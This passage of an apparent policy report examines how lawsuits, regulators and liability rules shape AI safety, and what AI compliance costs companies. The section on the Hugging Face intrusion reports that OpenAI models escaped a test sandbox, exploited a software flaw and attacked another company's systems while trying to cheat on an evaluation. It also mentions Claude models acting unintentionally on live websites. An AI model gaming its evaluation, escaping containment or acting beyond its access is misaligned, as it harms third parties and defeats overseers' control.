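The states mainly allege that OpenAI told parents and other users that its products were safe when they weren't. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. A state can often win a deception claim by proving that a company misled consumers, without having to prove the hardest part of the families' cases, that a chatbot caused a particular death. But OpenAI could also comply more easily, by dropping its safety claims without making its products any safer.

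### Orders in Italy and California

Orders to withdraw a product provide clearer evidence of cause and effect. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. The Garante said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models and had no way to check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, and the Garante set conditions for its return. About four weeks later, OpenAI restored the service with fuller privacy notices, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and a step asking Italian users to confirm their age.

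These changes matched the Garante's demands so closely that the order almost certainly caused them, or at least brought them forward. Their effect on safety was probably small, because children could lie about their age and most of the other changes concerned privacy.

The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, about 20 months after ChatGPT had returned to Italy. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed, and a court in Rome annulled it in March 2026. OpenAI had changed ChatGPT within a month under the threat of losing the Italian market, but the fine probably led to very little change.

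The same pattern occurred on a larger scale at the robotaxi company Cruise. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The robotaxi also hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while attempting to pull over. On 24 October, the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Two days later, Cruise halted its driverless service nationwide. It then recalled 950 cars to change how their software responded to a collision.

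The financial penalties came much later and were tiny in comparison. Cruise paid $112,500 to California's utilities regulator, $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency and $500,000 to settle a criminal case. All three concerned incomplete or false reports about the crash rather than the crash itself. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion on the business.

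The suspension clearly stopped Cruise from carrying passengers without a driver in California. The national halt is harder to attribute to it, because Cruise had also lost the public's trust and faced federal investigations. The driverless fleet never returned to public use, so no one found out whether the new software would have made the service safer. Taking the cars off the road prevented further crashes involving them, but some of their passengers will have travelled instead in cars with human drivers, which also crash.

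### Safety plans under California's SB 53 and the EU code

Rules for frontier models have mostly changed what developers write down. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published voluntary safety plans in 2023, so when California's SB 53 made such plans compulsory in January 2026, it mostly made existing plans binding. A developer that ignores its plan now risks a fine as well as embarrassment.

In February 2026, the watchdog group The Midas Project made the first prominent allegation of a breach. It accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that OpenAI's own plan required. OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the plan called for protection against misaligned behaviour in such models. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It said the safeguards were meant only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, which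 this model could not do.

California does not seem to have fined anyone under SB 53 yet. The dispute shows how difficult enforcement could be, because the developer writes the standard that the state has to apply. A vague plan is easier to comply with than a precise one, so the law could encourage developers to promise less.

In the EU, a code of practice sets out one way for developers of general-purpose models to meet their duties under the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign have to find another way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter commits developers to assessing their models for severe risks and reporting the results to the European Commission's AI Office. Much of this reporting is confidential, so outsiders can't easily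 tell whether a signatory has changed how it tests its models or only how it documents the tests.

The AI Office may also find it hard to verify what developers report. In an open letter, several civil society groups and researchers warned that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

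Rules on labelling AI-generated content have produced a more visible change. More than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, signed a separate code on labelling, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese news outlet Yicai. OpenAI has extended its labelling to audio. The labels can protect people only if they survive editing and people look at them.

### The Hugging Face intrusion and the EU's first enforcement steps

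The most serious test of these rules came in July 2026, when two OpenAI models, including its flagship Sol, broke out of a secure test environment. They used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked into the production systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the models were trying to cheat on the evaluation they were taking, and calls this the first documented case of an AI agent escaping its test environment and attacking another company's production systems.

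高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The Act had required developers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce that duty until 2 August 2026, less than two weeks after the news broke. It is also debatable whether the duty covers an accident during a company's internal testing. Even so, a reporting system is of little use if officials learn of the year's most important incident from a public blog post.

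The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers took effect. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Developers whose models present systemic risk had to answer additional questions. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative and thinks it now expects developers to have their documents ready. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could help it find breaches that developers don't report.

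In November, according to Uuk, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent incidents, including how many there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. These are good questions, but they came about four months after the intrusion. The open letter's signatories want the Commission to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. There is no sign yet that the Commission has fined a developer of a general-purpose model.

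At least one developer changed its practices before those questions became public. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, and said it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension reduces the risk of another escape like OpenAI's. But several things could have prompted it, including the Hugging Face case, the White House's demand that developers disclose incidents, and Anthropic's own worry about what might happen next.

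In the United States, the state attorneys general also cite the intrusion in their lawsuits against OpenAI, according to Bernard and Hendrix, and Iowa makes a separate claim about the company's testing of autonomous agents. If that claim survives, a court may have to decide how securely a developer must test an unreleased model.

### Did legal pressure cause these changes?

A change that follows a lawsuit may have other causes. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat came a year after Garcia sued, but it also followed several other events. The Federal Trade Commission began questioning seven chatbot companies in September 2025. In October, journalists found a chatbot modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein on the app, and California's governor signed a law on companion chatbots. On 28 October, the day before the company announced its ban, a group of senators introduced a bill to bar minors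 from using AI companions.

Character.AI cited news reports and questions from regulators. This is weak evidence that the lawsuits didn't matter, because a company has little reason to credit a lawsuit it is fighting. Such a company still has some freedom to fix its product, since US courts generally don't let claimants use a later safety improvement to prove that the company was negligent or that the earlier product was defective.

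Meta's behaviour suggests publicity can have a similar effect. It announced parental controls for its AI characters in October 2025, after Reuters reported on internal guidelines that allowed its chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. But publicity and legal pressure are hard to separate here, because bad publicity can prompt investigations and Meta was already fighting lawsuits over social media.

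Internal emails and meeting notes could show when a company decided on a change and what worried its managers. Where each change applies could also help explain why it was made. If a developer protects teenagers only in places where their families can easily sue, liability is the likely reason. Character.AI's ban also covered Australia, which concern about its reputation explains at least as well as fear of American juries does. Running one version of the app may also have been cheaper.

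A more rigorous study could use a difference-in-differences design. If one state made chatbot developers strictly liable for harm to minors and a neighbouring state did not, researchers could compare how the same chatbots responded to teenagers in the two states before and after the law took effect. This would work only if developers adjusted their products state by state. Comparing developers with each other is harder because there are few large ones and nearly all of them face lawsuits.

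Deaths are too rare to be a good measure of safety. Suppose 2 million teenagers use an app and 6 in every 100,000 would die by suicide in a normal year, for any reason, which makes 120 deaths. A new safeguard that prevented 5% of them would save six lives and be well worth adding. But the yearly total would vary by about 11 in either direction by chance alone, so nobody could detect the effect in a single year's figures.

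Researchers would do better to measure what happens before harm occurs. An independent group could send the same test conversations to each chatbot every month, without showing developers the questions in advance, and record how often it gave a dangerous answer. Developers could report how many users under 18 get past their age checks and how many conversations show signs of a crisis. For agents, the equivalent would be the number of attempted escapes, successful or not, per thousand test runs. Developers already hold much of this data. The lawsuits in California may make some of it public because claimants can demand internal documents before a trial. If OpenAI settles first, the documents may stay private.

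## When can legal pressure make AI less safe?

Legal pressure can make AI less safe in at least two ways. First, a developer may avoid looking for dangers in its models because anything it finds could help someone sue it. Interviews with cybersecurity professionals suggest that fear of lawsuits does suppress findings. Second, a developer may cut its own safety work if the law makes the businesses that adapt its model responsible for the result. This second concern rests on economic theory alone.

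### Why a developer might prefer not to know

Ramakrishnan points out that if a company writes down a danger it finds in its product, a victim can use the record to help prove that the product caused the harm and that the company knew of the risk, which can lead to punitive damages. The company can also use its records to show that it took care, as OpenAI did in *Raine* when it told the court that the model had passed its safety tests before release. But it is hard to show care with a record of a danger that the company found and didn't fix.

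Suppose a developer suspects that its model has a flaw that would cause $50 million of harm. If it doesn't investigate, victims have a 20% chance of proving their case, so the developer expects to pay $10 million in damages. Investigating would lead to a $4 million fix that halves the harm, but it would also produce a report that raises the victims' chance of proving their case to 60%. The developer would then expect to pay $15 million in damages plus $4 million for the fix. Investigating would prevent $25 million of harm, but it would cost the developer $9 million more than not investigating.

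The developer in this example would investigate if the fix removed more than 80% of the harm. Liability is therefore most likely to discourage developers from looking for dangers that nobody yet knows how to remove, which probably include some of the worst risks of frontier models.

In a summary for The ALI Adviser, Ramakrishnan calls tort liability "actively perverse" in some respects. He thinks the problem is worse for AI than for most dangerous products. Makers of cars and chemicals also have reasons to avoid learning about hazards, but regulators can require them to test their products and disclose what they find. AI developers in the United States face far fewer such requirements, and outsiders depend on them to discover what their models can do.

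Strict liability would solve only part of the problem. Victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness, but they could still use the report to prove causation or seek punitive damages. Ramakrishnan also worries that a developer that learns it has caused a ruinous harm would have little left to lose, so it might rush out a risky model before the case is decided, hoping to earn enough to survive.

The best evidence that fear of lawsuits suppresses findings comes from cybersecurity. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed lawyers, investigators, insurers and company security teams. Some lawyers said they tried to prevent risk assessments that showed glaring weaknesses, according to the FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*. After a thief took the data of 100 million Capital One customers in 2019,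 a court ordered the bank to give its forensic report to the people suing it. Lawyers responded by limiting written reports further, according to Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022). That made it harder for hacked companies to learn from attacks, though interviews can't show how many later attacks fuller reports would have prevented.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that good records reduce a responsible developer's liability. They cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough documentation can do this for nuclear operators. They also describe a 1932 case in which a tugboat's lack of a working radio receiver breached the duty of care, even though going without one was common. By the same reasoning, a developer that skipped an obvious test couldn't excuse itself by saying that its competitors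 skip it too. This is a good argument for testing and keeping records, but it is weaker for a developer that fears what it will find.

In AI, the evidence on whether liability discourages disclosure is mixed. The states suing OpenAI cite the Hugging Face break-in, yet Anthropic still disclosed its own models' unintended actions, though the White House was demanding disclosure at the time. Lawsuits can also bring information out. Adam Raine's family alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch a day before Google. Nobody has measured whether liability leaves the public knowing more or less about AI risks overall.

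### How the law could reward looking

The law can require developers to test instead of leaving the choice to them. In the example, an expected fine of more than $9 million for not investigating would be enough to make the developer investigate. A duty to report incidents, like California's, is weaker. A developer can't report a danger it hasn't found, so a reporting duty on its own may give it another reason not to look. The law also needs to require testing, and someone has to check that the tests could have found a problem.

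Another option is to protect developers that disclose what they find. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a "safe harbor" for companies that discover violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them. These companies could receive reduced penalties or immunity, except in certain serious or bad-faith cases. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) also suggested safe harbors. If victims couldn't use the report in the example, their chance of proving their case would stay at 20%. Investigating would then cost the developer $9 million in total, compared with the $10 million it expects to pay if it doesn't investigate. But victims of the remaining harm would recover $5 million on average instead of $15 million.

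The protection should depend on disclosure. The lawyers in the cybersecurity study relied on attorney-client privilege, which rewarded secrecy because it generally protects a report only while the report stays confidential. US aviation offers a better model. Since the 1970s, pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a NASA-run scheme have usually been able to avoid a penalty. Pilots' use of the scheme doesn't show how many reports they would have filed without protection. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests voluntary, anonymised reporting to a government database of AI incidents, but there are so few frontier developers that their anonymity would be hard to preserve.

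Legislators could also make it more expensive for developers not to investigate harms. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages when a developer has harmed someone and either didn't take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm or didn't hire independent investigators. Doubling the damages in the example would raise the expected cost of not investigating to $20 million, just above the $19 million cost of investigating. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) proposes making developers that keep their methods closed prove that their model did not cause a reported harm. That would give them a reason to keep good records, but they might have to pay for some harms they didn't cause.

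Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability can fully solve the problem. Extra damages matter only if a victim sues and wins, and they add no deterrent for a developer that would go bankrupt paying for the original harm. Mandatory testing, checked by an independent body, therefore seems the most dependable remedy for frontier models.

### How a weak standard can lower safety

Legal pressure on one company can also change what another does. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyses a game between the developer of a general-purpose model and a specialist, such as a company that turns the model into a medical screening tool. A regulator first announces a minimum level of safety. The two companies agree how to split the revenue, then the developer builds the model and the specialist adapts it. Customers pay more for a safer product.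 If either company expects to lose money, it pulls out and neither earns anything.

In the simplest version, the developer adds an amount of safety d and the specialist adds s, so the final level is d + s. Revenue equals the final level, and each company's cost is the square of what it adds. If they split the revenue equally, their profits are:

- Developer: (d + s)/2 − d²
- Specialist: (d + s)/2 − s²

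Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 to the safety level, because further safety would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The final safety level is 0.5.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, which it already exceeds. The developer can now do nothing and rely on the specialist to reach 0.49 alone, which the specialist will do because it still makes a tiny profit. The developer loses 0.005 in revenue but saves 0.0625 in costs, and the final product becomes slightly less safe.

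The table applies the same formulas to several standards.

| Minimum standard | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.30 on the specialist | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.38 on the specialist | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.49 on the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
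| 1 on the specialist | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 on the developer, 1 on the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With an equal split, standards between 0.375 and 0.5 reduce safety. Below that range, the developer earns more by continuing to contribute. Above it, safety rises, but the developer does only enough to keep the specialist in business.

The result doesn't depend on an equal revenue split. In Laufer and colleagues' own worked case, the companies choose the split that maximises their joint profit under the 0.49 standard. The developer takes about 88% of the revenue and adds 0.245 to safety, and final safety is again 0.49. They also prove that, for any split that gives both companies a share, some standard below the unregulated safety level reduces safety.

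Standards on both companies can leave both better off, as the last row shows. They couldn't get this result through promises alone, because once the developer had added 0.5, the specialist could raise its own profit to 0.313 by adding only 0.25, which would cut the developer's profit to 0.125. The developer would expect this and refuse to go first. Legal standards make both promises credible, which Laufer and colleagues think may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation. This benefit depends on customers paying for safety. If they can't tell a safe product from an unsafe one, meeting a higher standard only adds to the companies' costs.

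### When weak standards do no harm

Tsoy (2026) reaches a different conclusion in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. Tsoy considers a market in which one developer supplies an AI model to several competing businesses. The developer first decides how much to invest in safety. Each business then bargains over its access fee before doing its own safety work.

Each business has a target level of safety work, the point at which another dollar spent saves it only a dollar in accident costs. If the developer's work falls short of that target, the business makes up the difference. A safety standard for businesses therefore changes nothing if it is below the target. A standard above the target increases total safety investment and never reduces the developer's share. A standard for the developer doesn't reduce total investment either. But if a standard is too strict, businesses may stop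 using the model or the developer may leave the market.

Two assumptions seem to explain most of the disagreement. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the unregulated specialist adds 0.25 to safety whatever the developer does, so final safety falls if the developer does less. A standard forces the specialist to make up the shortfall, which lets the developer cut back. In Tsoy's model, businesses make up the shortfall even without a standard, so a weak standard gives the developer no new opportunity to cut back.

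The other assumption is about when the companies agree on payment. In Laufer and colleagues' model, they agree on revenue shares first, so the developer keeps its share even if it then cuts its safety work. In Tsoy's analysis, they bargain after the developer has invested, so cutting safety reduces its fees. Suppose a developer with 20 business customers skips work that each of them must then do for $10,000. With equal bargaining power and flat subscription fees, each fee would fall by $5,000. The developer would lose $100,000 in total, so it would skip the work only if that saved it more than this amount.

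According to Tsoy, the results differ because Laufer and colleagues simplified costs and didn't model competition or bargaining directly. Leaving out competition probably matters least, since in Tsoy's approximation a business's safety work doesn't depend on how much its rivals do.

Neither analysis has been tested on market data, so it is unclear which is closer to reality. Tsoy's result is more plausible when customers can judge a model's safety before agreeing on a price. If they can't, a developer could cut its safety work without losing fees. Both analyses assume that the regulator can enforce its standards, and Tsoy's excludes catastrophic risks.

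Tsoy also considers liability. Moving part of the existing liability from businesses that use AI to the developer changes only the fees, because the developer passes the cost on. New liability gives companies a stronger reason to invest in safety, but it also makes AI less profitable, so they have less to gain from investing. If safety work could prevent only a small part of the added cost, total safety investment could fall. Even then, there might be fewer accidents, because companies would use AI less.

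### Should the law regulate models or uses?

A weak standard that applies only to uses can lower safety in Laufer and colleagues' game and has no effect in Tsoy's analysis. A moderate standard on the developer does better in both. In the game with an equal split, the specialist would still add 0.25 to whatever the developer had to provide. In Tsoy's analysis, such a standard can even raise the industry's total profit, because the developer otherwise gets only part of the benefit that its safety work brings to its customers. In both analyses, there is also a point at which the developer gives up, which in the equal-split game comes when the standard on the developer exceeds about 0.68.

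Regulating models also covers harms that occur before anyone puts a model to use, such as the Hugging Face break-in. *The Conscience Fallacy* cites the evaluator METR's argument that testing shortly before release is not enough because risks arise earlier, during development and internal use.

But a developer can't anticipate every use of a general-purpose model. A mistake that hardly matters in a grammar checker could be dangerous in a medical screening tool. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that users know best how they will use an AI system but may not know about limitations discovered earlier in the supply chain. Rules on how AI is used work better if developers have to tell their customers about the limitations they have found. The fear of creating evidence could discourage these warnings too, so a safe harbor may need to cover them as well as reports to regulators.

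The EU has postponed its main duties for high-risk uses, but its duties on general-purpose models already apply, so it at least doesn't rely only on weak rules for uses. The American proposal to stop holding developers responsible for other people's misuse would shift more liability to users. By Tsoy's reasoning, this might matter little, because customers facing more liability would pay more for a safer model. But a small customer that couldn't pay damages anyway would have little reason to pay more for safety.

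### What should open-weight developers have to do?

Laufer and colleagues assume that a company adapting a model can only make it safer, as does Tsoy. This assumption fits open-weight models badly, because anyone who downloads one can retrain it to remove its safeguards. The version that causes harm may then be much less safe than the one the developer released, and a standard for adapted models is hard to enforce against an anonymous user.

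Even responsible businesses might end up with less protection if they use open-weight models. In an extension of Tsoy's analysis, such a business does enough safety work to reach its own target but doesn't get the additional safety work a developer would do for paying customers, so the total is generally lower.

The law could hold each company responsible for what it controls. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes how the EU already does some of this. Under the AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk AI system takes on the duties of a provider, and the Product Liability Directive also covers the makers of defective components. An open-weight developer controls the training, the testing and the decision to release, but not what other people do with their copies. A duty to monitor every user or recall every copy would be impossible to meet, so it would in effect ban open-weight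 release.

A more practical rule would require developers to test, before release, what a model can do after someone has tried to strip out its safeguards, and to keep the weights private if the result is too dangerous. This would still restrict openness, but only for models that fail the test.

Liability alone might encourage developers to release models openly, which is the riskier choice. Ramakrishnan notes that misuse of a downloaded model is harder to trace, so a developer worried about lawsuits has a reason to choose open release. Negligence law gives the developer some reason to hold back, because a court could find that the release itself was careless, but strict liability does not. A required test before release would avoid the problem, because it applies whether or not anyone can later trace the harm.

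## What does compliance cost, and who bears it?

Complying with AI law costs a frontier developer very little compared with training a model, unless the law delays a release. But a start-up whose product the EU classes as high-risk could pay more than €200,000 in the first year. Both claims rest on rough estimates, because the EU hasn't started applying its main high-risk duties. The best measurements are of the GDPR's effects, and that law seems to have hurt small companies more than large ones.

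### Why a fixed cost weighs more on a start-up

A company pays some compliance costs once, such as setting up a quality management system, and others every year, such as audits. It may also lose sales while it waits for approval. For a small company, the most important factor is whether a cost grows with sales.

| Cost | Start-up with $2 million in revenue | Developer with $50 billion in revenue |
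|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost of $1 million a year | 50% of revenue | 0.002% of revenue |
| Cost equal to 1% of sales | $20,000 | $500 million |
| New product delayed by a month | $167,000, or 8% of revenue, if it is the only product | $417 million, or 0.8% of revenue, if it brings in a tenth of sales |

If the start-up paid the $1 million only once and its sales stayed the same, the cost would average 10% of revenue over five years. But it might have to pay before it had sold anything.

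Companies may pass some of these costs on to customers. A cost that rises with each sale usually pushes up the price, so customers pay part of it. A fixed cost doesn't change the most profitable price, so it comes out of profits at first. But if it drives some companies out of the market, the rest can charge more.

Delays from compliance can be as serious as the expense. The *AI Act Impact Survey* (Liebl and Klein, 2022) describes a healthcare start-up developing AI to predict dangerous brain pressure in intensive care patients. The start-up faced a wait of about a year for certification, which would cost €300,000–400,000. These burdens came from existing medical device rules, but the start-up was so unsure what the AI Act would add that it was considering making music software instead.

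### Where the AI Act figures come from

Many of the published cost figures for the AI Act go back to the *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, by Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), which the European Commission paid for. The researchers took a typical AI system that costs €170,000 to develop and estimated that meeting five requirements, such as human oversight and accuracy, would cost €29,277 a year, or 17% of the development cost. Companies would do some of this work anyway, so the researchers expected the extra cost to fall to about €18,600 by 2025.

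A company also needs a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for checking its own work. For a company with 100 employees and no such system, setting one up and certifying one product would cost €193,000–330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain the system. These figures come largely from interviews with one expert at Philips, although six of the 11 workshop participants who gave feedback thought they were the most realistic.

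Renda and colleagues estimate that about €167,000–236,000 of the first-year cost is the same whatever the company's size. A ten-person company would therefore pay roughly €18,000–25,000 per employee, compared with €2,600–4,000 at a company of 100. This gap is a rough estimate, because they simply assumed that half of most set-up costs were fixed. They also left out legal fees and the cost of delay, and priced staff time at €32 an hour, which most experts at the workshop thought was too low.

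Mueller (2021), in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, put the cost much higher, at €31 billion over five years, and predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20%. He worked for the Center for Data Innovation, part of a Washington think tank that receives funding from technology companies. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021), a reply from the institute that led the original study, objected that he seemed to have applied the 17% to all AI spending, although the study had assumed that only 10% of AI systems would be high-risk.

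CEPS was right about this. The study's own upper estimates for 2021 to 2025 add up to €2.4 billion, or €4.4 billion with certification. Even if a quarter of AI systems were high-risk, the total would be only about €11 billion. The Center for Data Innovation still stood by its forecast, according to Tech Monitor.

Mueller had a better case on small companies. He said one high-risk product could cost a small business up to €400,000, which matches the study's upper figure for setting up a quality management system and maintaining it for a year. Commission staff replied that most companies making AI already had such systems, so counting their cost would be misleading, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). That may be true of medical device makers, but Renda and colleagues expected smaller companies to be less likely to have one.

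In 2022, Liebl and Klein worked with several national AI associations to survey 113 European start-ups for appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI. Only 63 respondents estimated their compliance costs, and half of those gave a figure between €160,000 and €330,000. Respondents saw the figures from the Commission's study before giving their own, so their estimates are not independent support for it.

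The survey also found that 33–50% of the start-ups' systems could be high-risk, while the Commission had expected 5–15% of all AI systems to be. A more careful count, appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026), used a language model and human reviewers to classify 628 German AI start-ups from their public descriptions. Of the 559 with a clear result, 25.4% were high-risk. Bavaria's digital ministry funded the study.

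That doesn't show the Commission was wrong, because the count covers companies rather than systems. The start-ups had about four uses of AI each, and a single high-risk use was enough to classify the whole company as high-risk. If each use had a 7% chance of being high-risk, independently of the others, about 25% of start-ups would have at least one. High-risk uses probably cluster in the same companies, so the share of uses that are high-risk is likely to be above 7%, but it could still fall within the Commission's range.

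Later estimates are higher. Germany's Federal Statistical Office put the cost of compliance for a high-risk system at roughly $600,000 initially and $100,000 a year afterward, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE puts the AI Act's total cost at €3.3 billion a year, according to The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. Renda and colleagues gave the same figure as their upper estimate of the global cost in 2025. If DIGITALEUROPE took its figure from that estimate, it overstates the cost to the EU several times over.

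The savings from simplifying the law are just as hard to estimate. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) claimed that its changes to digital law could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Most of the savings itemised in the Commission's *Digital Package* come from changes to data and cookie rules, including €1.5 billion from exempting some cloud contracts.

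Eunews (2025) reported that simplifying the AI Act's technical documentation for smaller companies would save at least €225 million a year. That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's earlier study, which estimated that all five requirements would cost €347–726 million in 2025, with only about 15% of that going to documents and record-keeping. The AI market has grown since the study, but either its estimate was too low or the claimed saving is too high.

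### What do the duties on frontier models cost?

Nobody seems to have published a good estimate of compliance costs for frontier models. The EU's code of practice doesn't give one, and there is no obvious estimate for California's SB 53 either. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) suggests that complying with New York's RAISE Act would take 1,070–2,810 hours of work in the first year and 280–1,600 hours a year after that. Rinehart, a critic of the bill at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, got these figures by asking language models to read the bill.

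The US Commerce Department estimated that a narrower rule, its proposed reporting requirement for advanced AI, would take up to 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each. Industry groups said this was far too low. Rinehart's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025) checked the estimate with three language models, which gave first-year figures of 280, 380 and 1,140 hours. He concludes that official estimates tend to be too low, but for this rule one model's figure was below the official one and another was close to it.

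Even Rinehart's highest figure for the RAISE Act, 2,810 hours, would cost about $1.1 million at $400 an hour, which is small for a frontier developer. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts this year's frontier training programmes in the hundreds of millions of dollars, so the paperwork would add less than 0.4% to a $300 million programme. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027 on that trend.

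Paperwork hours don't include the more expensive part of compliance, which is testing and securing the model. If a law made a developer hire 50 more safety researchers at $1 million each, that would cost $50 million a year, which is a sixth of the $300 million training programme but only 0.1% of the large developer's revenue. Delaying a major model by a month would cost that developer $417 million. A law that requires permission before release could therefore be much more expensive than one that requires a published safety plan, even if both involve the same tests.

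### What happened to companies under the GDPR?

The GDPR took effect in May 2018, so economists can measure what happened to companies afterwards. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) compared companies in 61 countries and 34 industries according to how much their industry sold to the EU. Among companies exposed to the GDPR through those sales, profits fell by about 8% and sales by about 2%. Profits fell almost twice as much at small technology companies, but there was no significant effect on large ones.

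The larger fall in profits fits the idea that the law mainly raised costs. But the comparison depends on exposure to the EU market, so anything else that hurt industries selling to Europe after 2018 could explain some of the difference.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of available apps left after GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half. Many apps have hardly any users, so losing a third of apps does not mean losing a third of app use. The loss of new apps may matter more, because it is hard to predict which of them will become popular. GDPR covered the whole European market at once, which left no unaffected group of apps for comparison, and other changes to the store may have contributed to the declines.

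The clearest evidence on competition comes from *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023), which tracked the outside vendors that more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and measuring traffic. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the websites cut their use of these vendors by 15% for EU users. They were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, and a standard measure of market concentration rose by 17%, mainly because Google and Facebook gained relative share.

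The overall rise in concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely. Fixed costs are one likely explanation. Another is that a website owner who worries about being blamed for a vendor's mistakes may feel safer with a well-known vendor. Hospitals and banks might choose AI suppliers in the same way.

### Do strict rules protect incumbents?

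Critics often argue that strict rules protect dominant companies, and the GDPR evidence supports this for rules that apply to businesses of every size. The AI Act's high-risk duties could have a similar effect, since a large software company can spread the cost of one quality management system over dozens of products, while a start-up has to recover it from a single product.

The argument is much weaker for frontier models. A new company that can raise $1 billion to train a model can afford a few million dollars for safety plans and incident reports, and it will find chips and researchers much harder to get. OpenAI, Google and Meta also all opposed SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, which suggests the largest companies don't think strict rules always help them. OpenAI later asked for a stronger SB 53, perhaps to burden its rivals or perhaps just because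 it prefers clear rules.

Liability can favour small companies, since a developer with too few assets to pay damages in full has less to lose than a richer competitor. Compulsory insurance would remove this advantage, but it would also add a cost for start-ups.

### What size thresholds miss

The usual remedy is to exempt smaller companies. California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and adds duties for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York has adopted almost the same thresholds. It exempts companies that only use other developers' models or build applications on them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*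 (2026).

Thresholds as high as $500 million in revenue largely solve the cost problem, because a company that has just reached that level would pay 0.2% of its revenue to meet a fixed cost of $1 million. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) adds that a regulator with only a few developers to supervise can review their work faster and more thoroughly.

Revenue and computing thresholds don't reliably identify danger. A new company with $5 billion from investors and no sales could train one of the world's most capable models and still escape the duties that depend on revenue. Computing thresholds go out of date because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 2 × 10^26 operations today and the requirement halves every year. In two years, a developer could reach it with 5 × 10^25 operations, half of a 10^26 threshold.

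The number of employees is an even worse guide to risk. The EU lets small and medium-sized companies file simpler documentation, and the Commission's package proposed extending this to 8,250 somewhat larger companies. But a company with 30 employees can run an AI system that screens millions of job applications. Simpler forms are reasonable for such a company, but weaker testing would give applicants less protection just because the software came from a small supplier.

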